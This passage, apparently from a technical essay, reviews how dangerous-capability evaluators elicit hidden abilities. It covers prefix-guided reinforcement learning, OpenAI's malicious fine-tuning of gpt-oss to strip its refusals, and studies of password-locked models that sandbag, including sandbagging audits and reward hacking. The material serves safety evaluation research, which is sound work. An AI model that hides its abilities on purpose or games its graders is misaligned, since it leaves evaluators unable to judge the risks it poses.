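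The algorithm in the proof also differs from the one in the experiments. The proof's algorithm draws prefixes of every length and learns a separate function to predict reward, while the experiments used three fixed prefixes per problem and no such function. The bound gives a reason to expect prefixes to help, but an evaluator can't use it to estimate how many rollouts a real test would need.

For the comparison with standard reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues construct a worst case in which the gap between the two final scores is at least

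1 − TN·e^(−H),

where H is the length of the solution and TN, the total number of rollouts, is much smaller than e^H. In the example behind the proof, the model must guess a hidden string of H binary digits and earns reward only if all of them are right. (The proof itself gives a slightly weaker bound, 1 − (TN + 2)/2^(H−1).) With 40 digits, a million random attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right string. With prefixes, the model can learn the last digit first and work backwards, much as Salimans and Chen's agent did in its Atari game.

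In this example, however, the prefix is part of the answer. The untrained model would need about a trillion attempts to find the string, so the stored solution has to come from a policy that has already learned it. Standard reinforcement learning does worse because it lacks that information. An evaluator could not conclude from the trained model's perfect score that the original model had learned the string.

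### Whether the assumption holds for human text

Taken literally, the assumption about μ probably holds for most written solutions. A large network can memorise a thousand texts, so some setting of its weights would reproduce them. The assumption fails if the solution contains something the model cannot output, such as a diagram, or a mouse click when the model can use only a command line.

The more practical problem is that the model may assign a human solution a far lower probability than anything it would write itself, which makes KL(μ‖π₀) larger. If the KL term were 100 times as large, keeping the bound's first term the same would take 100 times as many updates. A reasoning model also rarely writes in the condensed style of a human solution. Setlur and colleagues took all their prefixes from language models, so their experiments do not show how much these differences matter.

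### Training on guided problems alone

To study transfer directly, Setlur and colleagues removed the unguided problems from training and used only prefixes whose lengths fell within a fixed band. They then tested the model with prefixes of every length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at progressively shorter ones, and finally on the unguided problems. Improvement on the unguided problems took more steps when training used only very long prefixes, but it was still measurable after 800 steps.

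This is a stricter test of back-generalization than the main POPE experiments, which also rewarded success on unguided problems.

Some of the transfer may come from the model getting better at finishing partial solutions, as in Qu and colleagues' account of POPE. Setlur and colleagues call this explanation stitching and argue that it is incomplete, because training on guided problems also changed how the model began unguided ones. As evidence, they trained on prefixes of a single stored solution for each of two hard problems and counted how often a keyword associated with a strategy appeared in the rollouts. On one problem, more than 90% of the prefixes lacked the keyword, yet its frequency in guided rollouts and in the early part of unguided rollouts rose and fell together.

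The other problem tested what happens when the prefix contains a poor strategy. More than half of its prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which tells whether a network can have a given number of links at each point. About 90% of guided rollouts also mentioned the theorem at the start of training, but this share fell steadily while mentions of a theorem by Dirichlet rose from under 2%. The unguided rollouts shifted in the same way.

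A prefix therefore doesn't force the model to keep using the approach it contains. This is useful for an evaluator, since a human expert may choose an approach that suits a person better than a model. But the stored solution that used the Erdős–Gallai theorem had reached the right answer, so the experiment shows that a model can drop an inefficient approach. It doesn't test whether a model could recover from a prefix that can't lead to a correct answer. Counting keywords is also a rough measure, because a rollout can mention a theorem without relying on it.

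In another experiment, the researchers replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. They used two problems that can both be treated as questions about networks. One asks how many games each of 30 teams in a league can play under certain conditions, and the other asks about friendships among 300 people. After training on the league problem with the solved friendship problem in the prompt, the model reached a pass@4 of 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had never had to solve during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem alone reached 18% and transferred little. An unrelated geometry problem in the prompt gave no comparable benefit.

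The 60% calls for caution because the answer to the friendship problem, 151, was in the prompt throughout training. The researchers checked for copying and found that the printed solution had hardly become more likely, so word-for-word memorisation is improbable. But if the model restated the solved example while working on the league problem, training could have reinforced the short answer without the rest of the text.

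Setlur and colleagues suggest that the model forms similar internal representations when it reaches the same idea in different words. If so, rewarding the model for what it does after a prefix would also change what it does when it reaches that idea without the prefix. They present this as speculation and did not measure the representations.

### Prefixes from another model

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an outside expert writes the prefixes, and the model might never have produced the same text. Prefixes from a different model family come closer to this situation than prefixes from the model's own solutions. When Setlur and colleagues trained Llama with prefixes from Qwen, it improved about as much as it did with its own, both on the training problems and on AIME.

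Training on guided problems alone was more fragile. After 800 steps on mostly long prefixes from Qwen, Llama had still made only limited improvement on shorter prefixes and unguided problems. A broader range of lengths worked better, so an evaluator with a human solution should probably make prefixes by cutting it at several points, including some near the start.

In the reverse direction, Llama's prefixes helped Qwen noticeably less, both on the training problems and on AIME. The researchers attribute this to Llama being the less capable model, whose solutions are less likely to reveal a useful strategy. If so, human experts' solutions should make good prefixes. However, both models write in a similar long, exploratory style, so the success of Qwen's prefixes is encouraging for human ones, but human prefixes still need to be tested.

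### Training on the demonstration as well

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Prefix-RFT, a method that also teaches the model to write the prefix. For each problem, the model generates seven rollouts from the beginning and one that continues the opening of a demonstration. All eight form a single group, and the advantage of the rollout that continues the demonstration applies to both its prefix and its continuation.

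If only the guided rollout succeeds, training makes the demonstrator's opening more likely. When the model never solves a problem from the beginning, all of the positive signal comes from rollouts that start with that opening.

To limit the demonstrations' influence, Huang and colleagues trained on only the 20% of prefix tokens where the model was least certain what should come next. When they raised the share to 80%, the model quickly began to match the length of the demonstrations instead of getting better at the problems. They started with prefixes that were nearly complete demonstrations and introduced shorter ones as training went on.

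The demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger AI model. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.8% after Prefix-RFT, compared with 45.5% after plain reinforcement learning, 44.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 48.2% after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 41.0% after Prefix-RFT with all of the about 46,000 demonstrations and 37.6% with 1% of them, compared with 30.0% after plain reinforcement learning. The method may therefore suit an evaluator who can obtain only a few hundred demonstrations.

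Huang and colleagues also measured how closely the smaller model imitated its demonstrations, which in this experiment came from another small model. They used the average loss per token, which is lower when the model assigns the demonstrations a higher probability. The loss began at 0.67. Plain reinforcement learning raised it to 0.81, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.35 and Prefix-RFT to 0.45. By this measure, Prefix-RFT moved the model about two-thirds as far towards the demonstrator as fine-tuning did.

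On 256 training problems that plain reinforcement learning had struggled with, the fine-tuned model solved 85% within 16 attempts, while the plain reinforcement learning model solved 14%. Prefix-RFT scored between them. Imitation evidently made many of these problems solvable, which fits the grid puzzle in *PIVOT*, where a model improved only once it was also trained to reproduce the prefix. An evaluator who wants the highest possible score may prefer to train on the demonstration. One who wants to know what the model could do before training has good reason to mask it, although masking can't stop the model from learning ideas that it restates in its own words.

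### Replaying actions for agents

In mathematics, the text of a prefix contains everything the model needs to continue. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line, also depends on the state of the machines it works on.

Suppose an expert's prefix for a simulated intrusion ends just after the expert has logged in to a server and copied a program onto it. If the evaluator only pastes the transcript into the prompt, the model reads that the program is in place, but the newly started server doesn't have it, so a sensible next command fails. Worse, if other rollouts in the group succeed by another route, training makes that command less likely.

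*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this problem in software engineering. Its method, Prefix Sampling, saves the model's responses from an earlier rollout and replays the first part of them in a fresh environment. The usual software interprets and executes each saved action, which rebuilds the files, tool outputs and conversation. The model then continues from that point, and training ignores the replayed tokens.

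The researchers chose prefixes to bring the success rate close to 50%. A group of eight rollouts with k successes contains k(8 − k) pairs of a success and a failure. That makes 16 pairs when four succeed but only 7 when one does, so an even split gives the most contrast to learn from. If one or two of the eight succeeded, the model continued from the opening of a success. If six or seven succeeded, it continued from the opening of a failure, which made the task harder. The method adjusted prefix length during training to keep the success rate near 50%.

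On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, Qwen3-14B matched the baseline's best score in about half the time and then peaked slightly higher, at 29.5% compared with 27.4%. Qwen3-32B trained about 1.5 times as fast as its baseline, but its peak of 42.2% was no higher than the baseline's 42.6%. Each comparison used one training run per method. The evidence that replay speeds up training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises the peak score.

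An evaluator would mainly need the half of the method that helps with hard tasks. In a mathematics experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, training with that half alone reached its best score in 186 steps, compared with 211 for the baseline and 110 for the full method. Zhu and colleagues also discard every group in which all eight rollouts fail, so their method can't start on a task that the model almost never completes unless the evaluator supplies a success from elsewhere.

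Replay would work with such a success, including a human one, provided that the expert used the same commands and tools as the model and that the same actions led to the same state each time. Zhu and colleagues saw no failures caused by replay, but warn that some tools behave unpredictably. For example, a test network might generate a new password or address whenever it starts, so a saved command containing the old one would fail. An evaluator should compare the replayed outputs with the recorded ones before the model continues. If they often differ, the evaluator could restore a saved copy of the machines instead.

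### Whose success the prefix comes from

If the prefix comes from the model's own success, the evaluator already has a rollout in which the model completed the task without help, and that evidence remains valid whatever happens in training. Training then shows how reliable the ability can become, which affects how many people could use it. Since the model took every step in the prefix by itself, a rise in the unguided score can't be due to an outsider's ideas in the prefix.

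However, sampling until the grader accepts an answer also selects lucky guesses, and the more attempts a problem takes, the more likely the accepted answer is to be a guess. The answers to the three problems in the experiment with solved examples were 3, 29 and 151, and a model can reach numbers like these through faulty reasoning. An evaluator should therefore read the successful rollout before treating it as proof of ability. The rollout must also come from the model under test, because a correct solution by Qwen is no evidence that Llama could have found one.

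A human prefix gives no such proof. If a model fails 10,000 times, trains on the opening of an expert's solution and then succeeds in 30% of unguided rollouts, training may have made a rare approach common, or the model may have learned the approach from the expert. The final score is the same in both cases. (Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its earlier abilities even without outside text.)

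Human prefixes are most useful when evaluators have no successful attempts by the model to take prefixes from. Success may be too rare to find within the sampling budget, or the model may withhold the ability on every attempt. A sensible order is to search the model's existing rollouts for a genuine success, sample more if the budget allows, and use an expert's solution only for the tasks that remain. Evaluators should report results from those remaining tasks separately, because they have no proof that the model could succeed on them before training.

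## Reinforcement learning in OpenAI's worst-case risk evaluation

OpenAI used reinforcement learning in a dangerous-capability evaluation before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, and the developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards later. A test of the released version therefore covers only part of what people will be able to do with it. For this reason, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

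Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, a figure that means little once outsiders can change the weights. Wallace and colleagues used a two-stage procedure that they call malicious fine-tuning. The first stage used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, so that the model would no longer withhold abilities by refusing. It brought refusals close to 0% and kept the model's general abilities intact. The second stage trained the model in either biology or cybersecurity to address tasks that it attempted but failed.

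### The assumed attacker and the tests

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do.

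OpenAI measured the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but OpenAI left that category out because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

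In the biology track, the model learned to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. In the cybersecurity track, it had a command line and a browser, and it trained on capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. Contestants in these challenges break into a deliberately vulnerable program to obtain a hidden piece of text called the flag. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for testing. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, none of which were in the training set. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps into a complete intrusion.

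For comparison, the researchers tested OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already rated below High in both areas. In biology, they also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### The scores and the release decision

The table combines results from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the same evaluation.

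| Test | Human reference score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological risk | about 20% (experts) | above the reference |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | below the reference |
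| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (strong expert) | below the reference |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | none | 3 points below o3 |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | none | 0% |

The largest change was in the long written answers, where the released model scored zero because it refused to reply. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The evaluation was therefore much better at uncovering withheld answers than at adding skill.

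According to the paper, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and scored lower on the other three biology tests. In the model card, however, o3 leads on the multiple-choice test too. This may be because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

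OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. This second judgement depended partly on models released during the work. DeepSeek R1 was the main open-weight comparison at the start, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI's own tests showed that they came close to gpt-oss.

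Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. For judging a single release, that error is on the side of caution. But a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach the High threshold, and they warn that developers should also watch the absolute level of capability.

### Where the scores stayed flat

Reinforcement learning did little to improve cybersecurity performance. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed a cyber range without help.

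Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why more training on cybersecurity changed so little. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, since the fine-tuned model did not try it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, abandoning promising approaches, or giving up and guessing. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so the small effect did not surprise the researchers.

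General weaknesses of this kind can make success on a long task very rare. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 20-step intrusion in about 1% of attempts. If an expert had already done the first 15 steps, the model would succeed in about 33%. These figures are invented, and real steps differ in difficulty. Reinforcement learning from the later starting point could reward the attempts in which the model managed its time and tools well.

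The zero on the ranges is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test and reported pass@12. If there were 30 trials per range, 30 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% on that range, at 95% confidence. An attacker with that success rate would have a 70% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. If all five ranges were equally hard, the 150 failures together would lower the limit to about 2% per attempt, which gives a 21% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts.

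The evaluation can't show whether reinforcement learning on the ranges would have stalled, because the researchers trained only on capture-the-flag challenges and then tested whether this improved performance on the ranges. They don't report how many of the training challenges the model failed on every attempt. Those challenges may have contributed nothing to the training, and the easier ones may have dominated it, as happened in the mathematics experiments of Qu and colleagues. The paper gives too little detail about the training to check either possibility.

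For the professional challenges, there is direct evidence of rare successes. Wallace and colleagues measured how the score rose with the number of attempts and fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where α allows for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. With α = 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. With α = 0.5 (an invented value), 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. From the fitted curve, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They consider this feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches public code for weaknesses in private, but a deterrent for one who must stay unnoticed on a live system.

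The estimate of 367 is an extrapolation. The formula eventually reaches 100% whatever the data, so it assumes that the model can solve every challenge given enough attempts. If the set contains many challenges that the model can never solve, no number of attempts would reach 75%. Still, the rising curve means that the model solves some challenges only after several failures. An evaluator could take prefixes from those successes, as PrefixRL does.

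In biology, the researchers tried consensus voting, which takes the most common answer from several copies of the model. Adding more votes did not improve performance. Voting suits multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing would eventually hit every right answer, but it can't reveal rare successes. If the model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in most of the others, voting selects the wrong answer.

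### Demonstrations and hints

Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss on complete demonstrations, which were successful attempts by a precursor of o3 at some of the training challenges. In a second version, they had gpt-oss reword the demonstrations first, in case the other model's style was the obstacle. Neither version improved the scores. A separate method, in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best, raised them only slightly.

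This result is discouraging for imitation but has less bearing on human prefixes. The demonstrations covered only challenges that another AI model could already solve, many of them at high-school level. An expert could write the start of a solution to a task that no available model completes. The training also made the model reproduce the whole demonstration, which POPE avoids.

The cyber ranges came closer to using prefixes. OpenAI prepared each range in three forms. In the first, the model received only the goal and a login key. In the second, it also received a rough plan, and in the third, part of a program that solves the task. This partial program fully qualifies as a partial solution, but OpenAI used it only to measure how much help a model needs, and published scores only for the first two forms.

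The published accounts disagree about whether hints helped any model solve a range. The paper puts every model at 0% on the ranges "unless they were given hints", which implies that hints produced some successes. The model card states that no model solved any range with or without them. If the paper is right, OpenAI already had guided tasks on which reinforcement learning could have started. Otherwise, a plan was not enough help, and an evaluator would have had to start from the partial program or from a later point in the intrusion. Wallace and colleagues also found that the model made too little use of the hints, which would be an obstacle for any method that relies on the model building on someone else's work.

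### How close the estimate comes to the worst case

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full capabilities. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Their software for running the model was simple, and other researchers have obtained better results by dividing an attack among several cooperating agents.

An attacker might also improve gpt-oss by restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had removed from its original training data. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology training data had not been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, so restoring the material might bring no quick gain. But this evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not retrain gpt-oss on the missing documents. Princeton CITP's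 *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* gives some reason for caution. In its tests on open-weight models of DNA and proteins, harmful knowledge could persist despite filtering, and common techniques could recover it.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. The most detailed public account comes from METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI responded by adding training material on faulty laboratory procedures, reporting refusals separately from failures of ability, and showing how scores changed with more attempts. METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations.

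The main remaining dispute was over the threshold for High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process", and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them.

METR points out that o3 exceeded the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for placing gpt-oss below High therefore rested on the model's failure to find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI strengthened that case by adding TroubleshootingBench, on which every model also scored below the experts. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether raising the score a few points through better elicitation would have changed the decision.

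METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask about attackers with more resources than the study assumed. For example, a biotechnology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and then publish the new weights, which others could misuse. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, though it says its conclusions did not change.

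### Reinforcement learning in other evaluations

OpenAI had tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini before the gpt-oss tests. It also uses the first stage, which removes refusals, on other models, including ChatGPT agent. Removing refusals seems to be a more established practice at OpenAI than training models to be more skilled in a dangerous field.

Descriptions of other evaluators' work put more emphasis on methods that don't change the model's weights. AISI's protocol lists prompts, tools, repeated sampling, software that guides the model through a task, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. These are examples, so AISI may also train models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing a 2026 OpenAI model with benchmarks and open-ended manual exploration. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities.

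This emphasis partly reflects what someone misusing a closed model could do. An ordinary user can change the prompt and add tools, but can't run training the developer doesn't offer. An outside tester without access to the weights is limited in the same way. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger if someone might steal the weights, or if the model might be withholding an ability that prompts can't bring out.

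No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to have started reinforcement learning from human prefixes. OpenAI's partial programs for the cyber ranges come closest, but nothing suggests that the company trained on them.

### What human prefixes would require

Capture-the-flag challenges would be the easiest place to start. Contestants often publish explanations of how they solved a challenge, and OpenAI had to block the websites hosting them so that gpt-oss could not look up the answers. These explanations could serve as human solutions for training, and using them would add little risk because they are already public. A program can also check whether a submitted flag is exactly right.

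The model may have read public solutions in its original training. A prefix could then help it remember the rest of the solution rather than solve the challenge. An evaluator could avoid this by choosing competitions held after the model's training data ends, which for gpt-oss was June 2024.

For more realistic intrusions, an expert has to complete the task and record every command for replay. A single fixed network is a poor test after training because the model may have learned its addresses and weak points. The evaluator would need several variants of the network, with some reserved for the final test.

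Biology takes even more expert time. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues had scientists with doctorates write down more than 100 laboratory procedures from their own work. They kept 52 after a quality check, and 12 other experts answered questions about them to set the human score. Another 19 scientists set the human score for ProtocolQA. Both tests use short-answer questions about mostly harmless work. Writing complete solutions to dangerous tasks would require people with rarer skills, few of whom may be willing or legally free to do it.

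An evaluator probably could not commission this work in the weeks before a release. If 50 solutions took two expert days each (an invented figure), the writing alone would take 100 expert days. METR had to limit its recommendations to what OpenAI could do in 14 days. Evaluators would do better to prepare the solutions in advance. A complete solution does not depend on the model, so they could reuse it for later models and choose a new cut point for each.

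Grading would be the harder problem in biology. OpenAI scored the long written answers using another AI model with detailed marking instructions, and adjusted both the model and the instructions after checking the marks with a biosecurity expert. That may be adequate for scoring a finished model, but using it in reinforcement learning would risk reward hacking. Questions about a procedure with one known mistake are safer to grade, and they test the weakness that kept gpt-oss below the experts. The expert's prefix could give the first part of a diagnosis and leave the model to find the mistake. The evaluator would then be measuring a skill that an attacker needs, without anyone writing instructions for an attack.

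A partial solution to a dangerous task is itself dangerous. Setlur and colleagues found that a prefix helps most once it includes the decisive step, which in a dangerous task may be the knowledge that a novice lacks. A short extract could therefore be nearly as sensitive as the full solution. The rollouts need the same protection, because some restate the prefix or go on to a complete, correct result, and evaluators normally keep them to look for errors.

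The trained model is even more dangerous because it no longer refuses requests and may no longer need the expert's help. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and published only a general description of the training, which makes outside checks difficult. METR saw transcripts and a description of the training data, but readers of its review can't see either. An evaluator could delete the trained model after the test, but then nobody could examine how it reached its score.

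## Testing elicitation on a capability known to be present

When an evaluator's best elicitation method fails, the model may lack the ability, or the method may have failed to elicit it. OpenAI's score of zero on the cyber ranges is consistent with both explanations. To learn how often a method misses an ability, researchers need to test it on a model known to have that ability, without using that knowledge when they apply the method.

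Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers then tried to bring the ability out by training without the password. They compared the result with the model's score when given the password, which shows what the model can do.

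They count a capability as present if the model shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. This makes absence hard to prove, because an untried prompt might still work. A human prefix falls between the two examples because it may supply part of the ability.

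### How the lock works

To lock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on two kinds of example:

problem → answer from a weak model

password + problem + password → answer from a strong model.

The usual password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn to respond only to the right one.

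The weak answers came from small models such as Pythia-1B (1 billion parameters). The researchers first trained these models a little on the task, because otherwise their outputs often weren't real attempts at it. The locked models mostly had 7 billion parameters. The researchers used separate sets of problems for locking, elicitation and the final test, so a model could not raise its score by memorising the test answers. Most of the POPE and PrefixRL results came from a less strict test, which used the training problems.

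A natural measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that elicitation recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

Suppose a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it. If training raises the score without the password to 46%, it has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

Prompting recovered almost none of the ability. On mathematics problems, Greenblatt and colleagues tried up to ten worked examples, paraphrases of the password and two well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), but only prompts very close to the real password raised the score. An evaluator who relied on these prompts would have concluded that the ability was missing.

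### How many demonstrations the models needed

Fine-tuning on correct answers worked much better. The table shows the results on the four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Source of demonstrations | Demonstrations needed | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | often one | close to password score |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | GPT-4 | often one | close to password score |
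| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | reference explanations | a few | well below password score |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | correct answers | a few hundred | close to password score |

The multiple-choice task probably took more demonstrations because each demonstration is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. A full solution contains many tokens that distinguish good work from bad.

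The shortfall in explaining faulty code did not come from a lack of demonstrations. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to produce the strong model for this task, and it had become better than the reference explanations. When they took the demonstrations from the strong model itself, the locked model came very close to its password score. Imitating someone else's work, including a human expert's, can therefore understate an ability that is fully present. (Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, also left a shortfall, however many the researchers used.)

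Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak models' own answers. These answers show none of the hidden ability, but the score still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Almost any training may slightly weaken this kind of lock. The researchers estimate that this effect explains only a small part of the gains from good demonstrations.

### How far unlocking spreads

Demonstrations of a dangerous task are expensive and hazardous to produce, so an evaluator would like to use harmless ones. Some results on locked models suggest this could work. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on 512 demonstrations from a single area and tested them on the others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one topic or one level of difficulty unlocked the rest completely. On the exam questions, demonstrations from one group of subjects usually unlocked the others, though not always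 fully. In a model locked on both mathematics and code, demonstrations of either one also helped with the other.

The spread was about as strong when each area had its own password, and it appeared even with a few demonstrations. However, models with several passwords were less well locked to begin with, scoring higher without a password and lower with one.

In all these experiments, the demonstrations came from an area where the model was underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a paper from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested demonstrations from areas where the model was not underperforming. The team built two password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges.

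Training Cedar on a single worked science question raised its score by 17% on capture-the-flag challenges and by 41% on a game of tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on a worked reasoning problem raised its score on similar problems by 7% but did not change its capture-the-flag score. Oak was hiding little or no ability on the reasoning problems, so training on them did not train it to stop hiding ability on other tasks. For both Oak and Cedar, a single correct demonstration of the task on which the model was underperforming restored its full performance.

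An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding a specific ability therefore needs training material from the task that requires it. The same probably applies to prefixes, although Taylor and colleagues did not test any. Prefixes from mathematics competitions, for example, would be a poor way to uncover a hidden ability to break into networks.

Taylor and colleagues also trained their models to stop refusing harmful requests, much as OpenAI did in the first stage of its gpt-oss evaluation. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most of the tests also fell, so a model can still underperform after it stops refusing. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden abilities by training away refusals, often with training examples much closer to the test tasks.

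A rise in the score after training doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging, because some of the models with no hidden ability also improved after a single demonstration. A team that investigated five models without knowing which were locked classified only two of them correctly, even after it was allowed to train them.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested two simple forms of outcome-reward reinforcement learning, which need a way to check answers but no demonstrations.

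In expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems once each. The trainer keeps the 64 best answers, breaking ties at random, and fine-tunes the model on them. The trainer repeats this cycle 50 times. In iterated direct preference optimization (DPO), the model answers each of 1,100 problems twice. When only one answer is right, training makes it more likely relative to the wrong one. The researchers ran 12 rounds.

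Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining faults, but only if the locked model gave enough good answers to begin with. Both did worse on mathematics, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, rarely finds a correct solution. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning could not find good answers to reinforce.

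Expert iteration depends heavily on how often the locked model succeeds at the start. If it succeeds 10% of the time, a round yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, only about six of the 64 chosen answers are correct, and the rest are failures picked at random. At 1 in 10,000, only one round in 16 contains any success. Iterated DPO has the same difficulty because two wrong answers give no preference, and GRPO likewise stalls when every rollout in a group fails.

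The researchers also tried a graded reward, for which another AI model rated each program from 1 to 5. This made training slightly faster, but it also led to a small case of reward hacking, in which code quality eventually fell because the highest-rated programs were not always correct.

### Middling demonstrations before reinforcement learning

An experiment in the appendix comes closest to using human prefixes. Greenblatt and colleagues took a model password-locked to imitate Pythia-1B and, before reinforcement learning, gave it 16 answers from a model that was better than Pythia-1B but worse than the locked model with its password.

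They varied three things:

- the source of the 16 answers, which was either Stable Zephyr 2B or Pythia 7B
- the amount of fine-tuning, either 8 or 64 passes through the answers
- the method of reinforcement learning that followed, either expert iteration or iterated DPO.

For comparison, they ran both methods on the locked model without any help. They also ran both methods on a model locked to imitate Pythia 7B, which had a better starting point.

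Fine-tuning on the 16 answers made the subsequent reinforcement learning much more effective, and the model often reached a high score in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. The answers only had to make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further, so they did not have to show the full ability. A prefix of a human solution has the same purpose.

The researchers also found that fine-tuning should stop earlier than it would if they went by the score on test problems. They used that score to choose the number of passes in the main experiments with demonstrations, where they considered 16, 32 or 64 passes for 16 demonstrations. Here, the shorter option is eight passes, which is below that range. A likely reason is that too much copying makes the model's own answers less varied, as Qu and colleagues found with full solutions.

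The middling answers were complete but often wrong, whereas an expert's prefix is correct but unfinished. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the answers, while POPE only puts the prefix in the prompt. That difference matters for a locked model because fine-tuning on outside answers may partly unlock it before reinforcement learning begins. The experiment is therefore good evidence that partial help and reinforcement learning work well together, but weaker evidence that a prefix in the prompt would be enough.

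### Harder locks and later tests

Fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes to a model, so a lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task of applying a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task with the lock built in from the start, while others acquired the lock after learning the task.

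The models with a built-in lock needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score, but the number was still small. Another variation used a change of language and notation as the trigger instead of a password. For example, the model solved mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish. These models were as easy to unlock as the ordinary ones, and reinforcement learning worked about as well.

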